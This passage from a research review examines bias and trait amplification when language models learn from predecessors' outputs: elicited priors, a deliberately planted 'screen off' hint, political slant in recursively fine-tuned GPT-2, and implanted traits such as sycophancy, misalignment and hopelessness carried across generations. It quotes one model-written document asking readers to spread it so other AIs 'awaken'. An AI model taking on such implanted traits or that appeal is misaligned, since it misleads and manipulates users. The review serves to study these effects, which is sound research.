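With w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7, this gives 0.79. The program used GPT-4's estimates to draw results for 32 new fragments and put these results in the next prompt. The distribution of estimates became stable after about seven rounds, or about eight when the protein could only switch the gene off. It resembled the distribution from the human experiment. Zhu and Griffiths had only the published plots of the human results, so they made this comparison by eye, as they did for all their tasks.

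They also tested whether the elicited prior could predict new causal judgements by GPT-4. For proteins that switch the gene on, a Bayesian model with this prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers and a typical error of 0.19. A model that treated all strengths as equally likely did almost as well, with 0.85 and 0.21. For proteins that switch the gene off, the elicited prior had the better correlation (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger error (0.27 against 0.26). The elicited prior may reflect something real about GPT-4's expectations, but using it hardly improved the predictions.

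The everyday quantities were male lifespans, film earnings, poem lengths, the reigns of pharaohs, film running times and cake baking times. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's for all six, although the distributions sometimes had different shapes. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, probably because they think of modern lifespans, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. Answers about lifespans settled after two rounds, but answers about film earnings took 11 of the 12 rounds, which left only one round to confirm that they had settled.

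Zhu and Griffiths then used the method for forecasts that GPT-4 tends to avoid when asked directly. They told it the year in which human-level AI had arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow. For the next round, they drew a new year for human-level AI between 2024 and the answer. The median answer settled at 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

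### When the end point is not the prior

In the coin experiment, GPT-4 received the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in 100 flips. The program then used this prediction as the coin's probability of heads to draw the next ten flips. Over the rounds, the predictions moved towards 0 and 100. People's answers follow a similar pattern, which Zhu and Griffiths interpret as a prior that GPT-4 and people share. Taken literally, this prior implies that most coins land on the same side nearly every time.

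Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation that needs no such prior. Suppose the model always scales up the proportion it sees, so after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips might include eight heads, and it then predicts 80. Once all ten flips are heads, it predicts 100, and every later flip is heads. The same happens with tails. This is the random drift that eliminates rare words from a text, so the chance of ending at all heads equals the initial proportion of heads, or 70% for a chain that starts with seven heads in ten. Of the chains that start with a fair coin, about six in ten would reach one end or the other within 12 rounds. The resulting histogram has two peaks and looks like a prior, but the procedure alone produces it.

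Zhu and Griffiths report that the coin chains converged after a single round, although the distribution kept spreading towards the extremes. To check the causal chains for convergence, they used a Mann-Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. If they also used it for the coins, it could easily have missed a distribution spreading equally in both directions.

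Cui and Yu propose varying the starting value. A chain of samplers forgets where it began, whereas a chain of learners who scale up the data ends at heads more often when it starts with more heads. They tried this with six models at temperature 1 and found several patterns:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | At 0 or 1, depending on the start as random drift predicts |
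| GPT-4o | Almost always at 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly at 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spread around 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Skewed towards low values |

GPT-4o's chains came close to total certainty that a coin would land heads, but Cui and Yu do not conclude that this reflects the model's beliefs about coins. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could leave the bottom of the scale but not the top, and nearly all of them eventually reached the top.

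They did not test the GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so the objection is a reason to doubt the coin result but does not refute it. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and comparing where these three groups ended would show whether the starting value mattered.

If a chain's end point depends on its start, the test shows that the chain is not sampling from a prior. But the end point can be independent of the start even when the model answers deterministically. In the lifespan task, all six models reached similar distributions from every starting value, which Cui and Yu take as a sign of random decisions. But the program's random draw in that task can erase the starting value by itself. Similarly, if a model always predicted superhuman AI exactly ten years after human-level AI, its median answer in Zhu and Griffiths's forecasting procedure would settle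 at about 2043 from any starting year, even though the model has no prior over the date. GPT-4's median of 2042 may reflect a prior about when superhuman AI will arrive, or only a tendency to add about a decade. Giving the model the same prompt many times would show more directly whether its answers vary.

A model may also have no single prior to find. The theorem assumes that all of a learner's answers follow from one prior by Bayes' rule. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) point out in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* that a model's answers to different questions need not fit any one consistent set of probabilities. A chain built from such answers can still settle on a unique distribution, but this is a compromise among the answers. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) infer priors without chains,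 from the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer. In one test, they gave small models a random string and asked how far each letter had been shifted along the alphabet. No answer was better than another, but the models favoured different shifts. Cheng and colleagues treat the inferred prior as a summary of behaviour and do not assume that the model reasons in a Bayesian way.

### A planted bias about a screen

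Ren and colleagues wanted to test whether a known bias grows, so they planted one. They used a rule-learning task called ACRE, short for Abstract Causal Reasoning. Each example lists some objects and whether a light is on, off or undetermined. From examples such as these, the model has to infer what each object does:

- B alone: off
- B and C: undetermined
- A, B and C: on

A suitable rule is that A turns the light on, B does not, and C's effect is unknown. The model states its rule and writes new examples from it, and the next generation infers a rule from those examples. Unlike in Zhu and Griffiths's chains, the model both infers the rule and writes the examples, so bias can enter at either step.

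With five objects there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules, few enough that Ren and colleagues could calculate the model's probability for each one from the probabilities of the words in its answer. Over the generations, the model's uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero, and it fell faster at lower temperatures. This agrees with their theory, but it is weak evidence of a pull towards the prior, because uncertainty would also fall if each chain settled on a different rule.

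The planted bias is a better test. Under a standard prompt, with starting examples that left the fifth object's role open, the model gave "undetermined" a probability of 82%, "on" 12% and "off" 6%. Ren and colleagues renamed this object "screen", which made "on" the most likely answer. They then added a sentence to the instructions: "Turn off the screen after the experiment." This sentence is irrelevant to what makes the light go on, but it made the model more likely to classify the screen's status as "off".

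They could adjust the strength of this bias. Placing the sentence before the examples made it much stronger than placing it after them. Writing "close the screen" weakened it because the word "off" no longer appeared. They used such variations to create six levels of bias and followed each for six generations. The probability of "screen off" generally grew faster when the planted bias was stronger.

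The hint stayed in the prompt of every generation, so it acted like a prior that all learners share, as the theory requires. The experiment does not show that the effect of a hint given only to the first model would grow in the same way.

Ren and colleagues also varied what they call the strength of the evidence by changing how many of the other objects turned the light on in the true rule, either one or four. The true rule always left the screen undetermined. With one such object, "screen off" approached certainty at five of the six levels of bias, while with four the bias took over less easily. They attribute this to competition between the prior and the data. With four objects, the light is on in more of the examples, which makes "screen off" harder to adopt.

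The examples did counteract the hint, but not as they would for an ideal Bayesian learner. If the other four objects all turn the light on, any combination that includes one of them has the same result whatever the screen does. Of the 31 possible combinations, only the screen by itself can reveal whether it turns the light on. If just one of the other objects turns the light on, between one and eight combinations can reveal this, depending on the remaining three. The supposedly strong evidence contains no more information about the screen than the weak evidence, and often less. An ideal learner would have followed the planted bias at least as readily with the strong evidence as with the weak. The model probably reacted to how often the screen was listed when the light was on.

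### Checking rules against the first examples

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues added a selection step. Each chain began with eight examples that fitted two rules equally well. Under one rule the screen was "off", and under the other it was "on" or "undetermined". The other objects were the same under both rules. The planted hint favoured "off", which the researchers defined as the correct answer, so the bias was helpful in this experiment.

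Some chains had no check. In others, the model compared its rule with the original eight examples at the end of each generation and revised it. In a third group, an outside program that applied rules without error made the comparison and told the model what was wrong. The results for the last generation were:

| Model | Who checks | First examples explained, out of 8 | Screen "off" | All 8 explained and screen "off" |
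|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Nobody | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| | The model | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| | Outside program | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Nobody | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| | The model | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| | Outside program | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Nobody | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
| | The model | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
| | Outside program | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nobody | 5.5 | 20% | 10% |
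| | Outside program | 6.5 | 30% | 30% |

Mixtral followed the instructions for checking itself too poorly to produce usable results.

Without a check, the final rules explained between 4.8 and 6.4 of the first eight examples, because mistakes had accumulated and later generations had no way to detect them. Both kinds of check raised this number. But self-checking had no consistent effect on the bias. "Screen off" fell by 30 percentage points in two models and rose by 15 in the third. Self-checking also halved the share of fully correct rules for Claude 3 Haiku, while the outside program increased that share in all four models.

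The outside check did not remove the planted bias. With it, the final rule had the screen as "off" at least as often as with no check. This follows from the design, because an accuracy filter can correct a bias only on questions that the evidence decides, and both candidate rules explain all eight examples. The program eliminated errors about the other objects, but the hint still determined the choice about the screen. If the hint had pointed to the wrong answer, the program would have accepted it.

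The samples were small. Ren and colleagues used ten true rules per model, and since the percentages move in steps of five, each is probably based on about 20 chains. A ten-point difference would then represent only two chains. The table also covers only the last generation, so it is unclear how much of the preference for "off" was there from the start. Mixtral's 20% is below the one in three expected from guessing, so the hint may not have worked on that model.

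Both kinds of check also brought the original examples back into the chain in every generation, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the evidence again rather than from the checking. A recent experiment on a different task separates these effects better. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For all six models tested, the chain learned less than a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered them all. By the end, the chain had reached about the level the single agent reached after four rounds.

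When the writer of each note could also read the record of every earlier round, chains recovered between 70% and 82% of this loss in the worlds where it was largest, with notes no longer than before. Telling writers to record their evidence or to revise the note they had inherited changed little. Liu measured lost knowledge rather than growing bias, but the models include GPT-6.1 Sol, which is far more capable than any model Ren and colleagues tested. Better models still lost knowledge, but in harder worlds.

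### Acronyms that turn into words

Unlike ACRE, Ren and colleagues' other prompt experiment did not have the model state its rule. The model read 20 acronyms with the words they stand for, such as "IL" for "infinite loop", and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next generation. An acronym counted as easy if it was also one of the 60,000 most frequent English words in a large collection of American texts, and as hard otherwise. Language models tend to favour common words, so Ren and colleagues predicted that easy acronyms would take over.

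The chains started with between two and ten easy acronyms out of 20. In some, each generation learned only from the one before. In others, a program chose its examples from a pool of everything written so far, either at random or from the hard acronyms alone. The share of easy acronyms in the last generation was:

| Easy at the start | Previous generation only | Random choice from the pool | Only hard examples chosen |
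|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 91% | 22% |
| 20% | 94% | 60% | 25% |
| 30% | 93% | 96% | 45% |
| 40% | 98% | 89% | 34% |
| 50% | 96% | 83% | 50% |

Without a filter, the share rose from every starting point, and in four of the five cases it passed 90%. The pool, which kept older examples in circulation and so ought to slow the rise, ended with a lower share than the unfiltered chain in three cases and a higher share in two.

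Ren and colleagues write that filtering for hard examples restrained the bias enough that the share of easy acronyms fell over the chain. Their figures show a fall only in the chains that started at 40%. The share did not change in the chains that started at 50%, and it rose in those that started at the three lower levels. The filter did keep the share far below the levels in unfiltered chains. But models that saw only hard examples still made between a fifth and a half of their new acronyms easy, so the filter had to counteract the same preference in every generation.

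A filter can also influence a property that the original bias does not determine. The average length in the last generation was between 5.2 and 7.7 letters when the program favoured long, easy acronyms, and between 4.0 and 4.4 when it favoured short, easy ones. Nearly all the acronyms were easy in both cases.

The acronym results varied widely between runs. For the hard filter, the reported spread around the average was as large as 43 percentage points, so the exact order of the figures is unreliable. The rise in unfiltered chains is clearer, but a general preference for common words may not be the only cause. People who invent acronyms often try to make them spell a word, and a model may have learned that good acronyms do so.

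It is also unclear whether the chains exaggerated the model's preference or only returned to it. A climb from 20% to 94% easy acronyms would not be an exaggeration if the model already made 95% of its acronyms easy with no examples in its prompt, but it would be a large one if that figure were only 60%.

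## Political slant and language structure under repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can leave a lasting slant in a model, unlike examples in a prompt. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a slant grows. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on real articles about US politics to produce generation 0, had it write continuations, fine-tuned on those, and repeated the cycle up to generation 10. The output leaned increasingly to the political right.

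### How far GPT-2 moved

To score slant, the researchers trained a classifier that gives each text a probability of being left-leaning, centre or right-leaning. In the study's first preprint, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the classifier labelled 47.9% of the articles GPT-2 wrote before any fine-tuning as centre and 46.8% as right-leaning, which leaves about 5% as left-leaning. Researchers using other prompts and measures have found GPT-2 mostly liberal-leaning, so its starting slant depends heavily on the method.

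In a May 2025 revision, the right-leaning share rose from 53.7% at generation 0 to a peak of 67.6%. The preprint shows a rise with all three ways of picking words from the model's predictions, including a deterministic one. This fits Wang and colleagues' claim, supported by simulations in the published version, that bias can grow even without the sampling errors that drive model collapse.

Some of the rightward shift did not come from model-generated text. Generation 0 was fine-tuned only on real articles, which Wang and colleagues describe as unbiased, but its right-leaning share in the preprint was already 54.5%, nearly eight points above the original model's. The next ten generations added at most about 14 points. A parallel chain that kept training on real articles would show how many of those points come from repeated fine-tuning on news of any kind.

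Wang and colleagues do not say plainly whether this was a restarted or a continued chain, so the slant may have passed through the text alone or also built up in the weights.

They explain the growth by dividing the model's weights into an unbiased part and a part that lies along a single "bias direction". Each small fine-tuning step reduces the model's prediction error, and if the step also points along the bias direction, the bias grows. This is almost a definition of amplification, because it does not predict when a step will point that way. According to *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), a political lean can grow, shrink or reverse under repeated training, depending on the lean of the human data. The rightward movement in GPT-2 is therefore not a general rule for language models.

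### A classifier reading damaged text

Wang and colleagues follow a 2016 NBC News article about why Donald Trump would find it hard to soften his position on immigration. The classifier gave the original a 99% probability of being left-leaning. It rated the generation 0 version as almost certainly centre and the generation 4 version as almost certainly right-leaning. The researchers saw the same shift when they read the texts themselves. The criticism of Trump's motives disappeared, "illegal immigrants" replaced "undocumented immigrants", and by generation 4 the text praised the president as "a man of action".

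But the generation 4 text keeps repeating that praise, breaks off mid-sentence, and credits Barack Obama with an order that bars travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. By generation 10, long stretches consist of the words "the president", and the probability that the text is right-leaning has dropped to 58%. A classifier must label even text like this, and a few repeated phrases may determine the label. The rising share of texts labelled right-leaning could therefore partly reflect which phrases GPT-2 keeps repeating.

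One test of this would be to insert repetition into left-leaning articles and see whether the classifier's labels move to the right. Another would be to ask readers to judge a text's slant without knowing which generation it comes from. The NBC example makes a political shift plausible, but it is only one article.

The researchers' index of text quality fell along the deterministic chain, but perplexity, a standard measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, did not reveal the damage. Perplexity also fell, which usually indicates better text, but here it fell because repetition is easy to predict.

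### Three countermeasures and a changed conclusion

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stop the bias from growing, all with deterministic output. For overfitting, they made 25 passes over the training data instead of five and turned off weight decay, a technique that discourages memorisation. This method is based on Taori and Hashimoto's theory, in which a model that reproduces its data faithfully adds little bias of its own. For preservation, they kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round of training. For accumulation, they trained each generation on all earlier datasets as well as the newest one.

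In the preprint, Wang and colleagues reported that Overfitting reduced the growth in slant at first but not in later generations, and further damaged the text. Preservation and Accumulation limited both slant and quality loss, and made the output less right-leaning. In the published abstract, however, they conclude that bias amplification persists even when countermeasures mitigate model collapse.

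The new conclusion appears to come from an additional experiment rather than a reversal of the original result. The May 2025 revision includes a chain that starts from centre-leaning articles only. Even with Preservation, the centre-leaning share of that chain's output grew from 72.9% to 88.2%.

The two results are compatible because Preservation pulls a model towards the real articles it keeps. Those articles counteract a slant to the right when they are politically balanced, but add to the lean when they are all centre-leaning. Wang and colleagues had warned in the preprint that Preservation and Accumulation might fail if the original data were biased.

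The centre-only chain may also not have exaggerated anything. Its original data were entirely centre-leaning, so its output, at 88.2% centre-leaning, still leaned less than the data. The chain may simply have been learning over several rounds what it had only partly learned from one round of fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a lean can grow even when collapse is prevented, but it does not show that the lean grows beyond that of the human data.

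### Do slant and quality loss involve different neurons?

Wang and colleagues also examined the 9,216 neurons, the small computing units that make up a network, in each of 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. The versions came from 11 generations in each of six setups. For each neuron, they tested whether its weight rose or fell with the right-leaning share across the 66 versions. They then repeated the test with text quality instead of the right-leaning share.

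In the preprint, the researchers found 553 neurons whose weights correlated with slant and only one whose weight correlated with quality, and inferred that slant and quality loss have different causes. But quality fell, and fine-tuning could only have lowered it by changing the weights, so a test that found one relevant neuron out of 9,216 probably missed most of the changes that lowered quality.

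The revision of May 2025 has longer lists, one for slant and one for quality, with 3,243 neurons in one and 1,033 in the other. They share 389. If the lists were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

3,243 × 1,033 / 9,216 ≈ 364

The overlap is close to what chance would produce. This is evidence against a single set of neurons driving both changes, but the overlap would also be near chance if either list were mostly false positives. The significance threshold, given in an appendix, is 0.05. Without a correction for the number of tests, about 460 of 9,216 neurons would pass by chance.

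A correlation of this kind shows that a neuron's weight changed along with the slant in these 66 versions. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as the number of training rounds, could explain the correlation. The published abstract makes a stronger claim, that the neurons are "responsible" for the two effects. To support that, the researchers would have to reset the slant neurons to their original values and find that the slant fell while quality stayed the same, then reset the quality neurons and find that quality changed while the slant stayed the same.

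### Restarting or carrying the weights over

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran restarted and continued chains side by side. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, and 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. Their bias score takes the difference between how often the model recognises each profession from men's biographies and from women's, then averages the squared differences across professions. A higher score means a larger gap.

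The model wrote new biographies in two ways. In one, it continued the opening of a real biography, so roughly half of the text in each generation was still human. In the other, it read three real examples and wrote a new biography. The bias scores were:

| Round | Openings, restarted | Openings, continued | Examples, restarted | Examples, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human data) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
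| 1 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows in both designs, and more strongly and steadily when the weights carry over. The scores support this conclusion only for chains that continued real openings, and only from the third round on. With three examples in the prompt, the restarted chain ended well above its starting score, while the chain that carried its weights over rose and then fell back almost to its starting score.

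That return does not mean the model had become fair. Over the same five rounds, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 42% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and its accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80% to 72%. A failing model can make more mistakes about everyone, which narrows the gap between men and women. On another test of gender bias, the same model scored higher at the end than it had after training on human data.

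Proskurina and colleagues also argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. After one round in the continued chain with real openings, the bias score had risen by 2.7 points and MMLU had barely changed. But the score had risen by a similar amount, from 10.3 to 13.2, when the model first trained on human biographies. The scores also jump by three or four points from one round to the next, so a single early rise is weak evidence that bias grows before collapse.

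### Sentence structure in two larger models

Repeated fine-tuning can also change the structure of a model's language. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested this in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) with Llama 2 and Mistral, which have seven billion weights each. They started from 50,000 passages of human text and ran restarted chains of ten generations, in which each model wrote 50,000 passages for the next. They repeated every condition five times with different random seeds.

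The researchers' main measure is compositionality, here the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammar. "The chef served soup to the guests" and "A clerk sent forms to the tenants" both have a giver, a thing given and a recipient, in that order. For many pairs of sentences, they calculated one distance for meaning, based on such roles, and another for grammatical form. The compositionality score is the correlation between the two sets of distances. It is 1 if both distances rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

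In Llama 2's unfiltered chains, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3 and then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Guo and colleagues had predicted this rise and fall from human experiments, such as those by Kirby and colleagues, in which learners simplify a language and then, if they don't need to communicate, remove useful distinctions from it. Guo's team argues that ordinary model collapse would cause only a decline.

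The rise is modest compared with the large fall that follows. Three collections of human writing averaged 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the peak is only one standard deviation above the human average. Accuracy on a separate test, in which the model translated new sentences into logical formulas, also rose and then fell, from 0.34 to 0.39 and then to 0.21. This makes it less likely that the rise is an artefact of the main measure.

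A simpler explanation is that the early generations dropped irregular or careless sentences, which made the remaining text look more systematic. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues started other chains from artificial text, generated by a small grammar with 12 verb patterns and past tenses that all ended in "-ed". The score started at 0.52, reached 0.54 at generation 3 and then fell to 0.33.

Guo and colleagues say that this rules out the simpler explanation, but a rise of 0.02 is too small to support that conclusion, since scores in the five runs from natural text ranged from 0.29 to 0.33 at generation 10. Irregularities could also enter the chain despite the artificial text, because every generation began from a model that had learned ordinary English, including irregular verbs. Later generations could then remove those irregularities.

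The control is more useful as a test for an attractor. Chains that started 0.11 apart ended 0.02 apart, as the theory of convergence to a shared prior predicts. Their final level is less certain, because the natural-text chain was still falling in the last three generations, from 0.38 to 0.31. The researchers' fitted curve reaches 95% of the convergence at generation 17.

### Three filters

In another comparison, Guo and colleagues added a selection step. In some chains each generation passed on everything it wrote, in others a random 70%, and in others the 70% that a larger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, scored highest. The larger model checked whether a passage could answer questions about its content, avoided contradicting itself and kept its meaning in a summary. The results for Llama 2 at generation 10 were:

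| Measure | Starting text | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on logical formulas | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Random filtering made almost no difference, so the benefit of the quality filter did not come from passing on fewer passages. A judge from a different model family, Flan-T5-XL, gave nearly the same compositionality score, 0.47. The quality filter slowed the spread of regular verb forms but did not stop it. Without a filter, rare irregular forms had become regular by generation 3 ("wrung" became "wringed", for example), while common ones such as "went" lasted much longer.

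Guo and colleagues interpret the filter as pressure to communicate, like the need to be understood in human conversation. But the judge may also have removed garbled passages, and a filter for fluency alone might have worked as well. Comparing the two filters would settle the question. In either case, a filter for clear and consistent text need not remove a political slant, since a slanted article can pass all three checks. Ren and colleagues' outside program likewise left the planted bias in place.

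Guo and colleagues also found that rare constructions disappeared first. The rarest quarter of sentence patterns kept 32% of their original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and similar devices disappeared several generations before plain statements. The researchers attribute this partly to how much such devices depend on context. However, the devices are also rarer than plain statements, and the researchers did not separate the two causes.

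### What a falling Zipf exponent means

Zipf's law describes how quickly word frequency drops from the most common word to the rarest. If *r* is a word's rank, its frequency is roughly proportional to

1 / r^α

In ordinary text, the exponent α is close to 1, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. In the unfiltered Llama 2 chains, α fell from 1.07 to 0.82. Guo and colleagues read this as a sign that rare words were disappearing.

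The exponent does not support that reading. A lower α means a flatter curve, on which less common words occur more often relative to the most common one. The most common word is about 1,600 times as frequent as the word ranked 1,000th when α is 1.07, but about 290 times as frequent when α is 0.82. Removing the rarest words while leaving the others in proportion would not change the exponent.

The number of distinct words halved from 28,412 to 14,209, which is direct evidence that rare words disappeared. With the quality filter it was 22,847, although that count came from fewer passages. Something other than the loss of rare words must have flattened the curve.

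If the reported curve fit every word, the most common word would fall from about 13% of the text to 4%, and the average unpredictability of a word would rise from 9.4 to 11.7 bits. The text would have half the vocabulary, but its words would be more evenly used. That is hard to reconcile with a chain that is losing variety, so the curve may fit only part of the vocabulary. The exponent at generation 10 was lowest at the lowest temperature, where one would expect the curve to be steepest.

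### Readable text and larger models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the NBC example was repetitive from generation 0, so GPT-2 chains are poor evidence on whether slant grows in text that people would still want to read. The seven-billion-weight models degraded less, and at generation 10 software could still parse at least 94% of their text. But Guo and colleagues did not measure political slant, so their study cannot show whether it grows.

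None of these experiments compared a small and a large version of the same model. Mistral changed somewhat less than Llama 2, but the two are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. When each generation passed on 5,000 passages instead of 50,000, compositionality peaked at generation 1 or 2 instead of 3. This agrees with the theory that more data slows a chain's movement towards the prior.

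## Implanted traits and preference training over many cycles

Nobody planted the political slant in GPT-2, so it is hard to tell how much of it was there from the start. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe and colleagues deliberately implanted traits and followed them through chains of newer and mostly much larger models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Rounding is idempotent because 3.7 rounds to 4, and rounding again still gives 4. If fine-tuning on a predecessor's output were idempotent, every later generation would show a trait as strongly as the seed model did. Many traits did hold steady, but many others faded, and under one kind of preference training, traits grew stronger.

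### Seven traits and one judge

| Trait | Example of an answer that shows it |
|---|---|
| Bliss | Tells a lonely user that "the Spiral sees all" |
| Lucky | Promises a busy user that a "golden thread" will guide them |
| Sycophancy | Calls it genius to replace all one's books with rocks |
| Hopelessness | Expects that any morning routine it suggested would be wrong |
| Misalignment | Recommends putting a whole bonus into one tech start-up |
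| Misanthropy | Predicts that humans will die out because emotion overrides evidence |
| NVIDIA bear | Warns a new investor off shares in the chipmaker Nvidia |

To make a seed model, Roe and colleagues trained the original model on a small set of model-written examples, typically extreme ones. They then asked each generation 12 questions that could bring out the trait without asking for it, such as "When is the best time to start a new project?" GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability GPT-4o-mini gave it. If it gave a probability of 0.4 to a score of 75, 0.3 to 80 and 0.2 to 70, they divided the weighted sum by the total probability of 0.9 and recorded 75.6.

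A chain counted as amplifying if its score at generation 4 or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

Two traits have names that are narrower or broader than what the researchers tested. For NVIDIA bear, the researchers asked about topics such as road trips and houseplants and had the judge score general caution, because they doubted that an opinion about one company could survive many generations. The misalignment examples were risky financial advice, but the questions covered everyday situations such as finding a wallet, so a high misalignment score means that the bad advice had spread beyond finance.

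### Fine-tuning on chat answers

Most of the fine-tuning chains were restarted, and each generation passed on its answers to open-ended questions about work, health and other personal matters. The researchers varied the number of examples used to create the seed model and the number of answers each generation passed on.

Chains trained on few examples gave erratic results. The lucky trait grew in Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each generation passed on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait fell almost to zero by generation 6. Results were more stable with larger numbers of examples. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant when each generation passed on 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 generations without growing.

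For hopelessness, the original Qwen3-4B scored about 2 and Llama 3.3 70B about 4.5. Some Qwen chains rose to between 83 and 99, while others with only slightly different numbers of seed examples fell back to the original level.

A possible explanation is that a few more examples can sharply raise a model's hopelessness score. In one case, 14 examples brought the seed model's score past 5, 16 brought it past 40, and 18 brought it past 80. Suppose that a model with a score of 40 writes 16 hopeless answers out of 40, and that the other 24 have no effect on its successor. The successor then also scores about 40. But if the model happens to write 18 hopeless answers, its successor scores 80 and writes 32 of them, and the chain's scores stay near the top of the scale. If it writes 14, its successor scores 5 and writes two, and the trait disappears. Chance could easily produce a difference of two,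 since the number of hopeless answers would have a standard deviation of about three.

This rough explanation would account for small chains ending at opposite extremes, but it fails for large ones. A model that passed on 1,000 answers would supply more than 18 examples of its trait, so the trait should have grown, but bliss held steady. With more data, models seem to match the proportion of answers that show the trait, rather than respond to whether the number of examples passes a threshold.

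### Repeating the chains that grew

Roe and colleagues reran settings in which they had seen amplification, with new random seeds and either the same seed model or a retrained one. The numbers of reruns that amplified again were:

| Trait | Same seed model | Retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarted | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
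| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness made up 36 of the 43 reruns with the same seed model in which a trait amplified again. The other traits did so in only 7 of 110 reruns, so most of the original cases were probably due to chance. Hopelessness usually amplified once a suitable seed model existed, whether or not the weights carried over.

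The near-total failure with retrained seed models is weaker evidence than it looks. A couple of examples could make the difference between almost no hopelessness and a lot of it, so retraining often produced a seed model without the trait, and the chain had nothing to amplify. These reruns show that implanting a trait with so few examples is unreliable. To find out what happens after a trait has taken hold, the researchers could have retrained each seed model until it matched the original's score.

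### Fine-tuning on documents

Models also learn from web pages and other documents, more and more of which are written by other models. To imitate this, Roe and colleagues gave a model an opening such as "Teenager wins national science competition", let it write freely, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the resulting text. They tested the bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA bear traits on four models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

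Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 chains, five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment both grew in some chains that passed on 30 documents per generation, but in none that passed on 50. For one of these cases, the researchers varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of examples per step. The trait decayed with most of these changes but still grew with several. They also ran continued chains on documents with Qwen3-4B and found no amplification.

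One blissful document ends by asking readers to share it so that other AIs will awaken. The request could not have any effect in the experiment, because every document went into training regardless of its content. On the web, people who shared it would add a selection step that these chains lacked.

### Direct preference optimisation

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, developers first train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

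They assume that each answer *y* has a reward r(y), and that the probability of someone preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends on the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The aim is a model that earns high rewards but stays close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The parameter β sets the penalty for moving away. The best possible model is then

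π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π(y) is the probability that a model gives answer *y*, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two rewards are compared. This means a language model's own probabilities can take the place of a reward model. Training minimises

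loss = −log σ( β × log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β × log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

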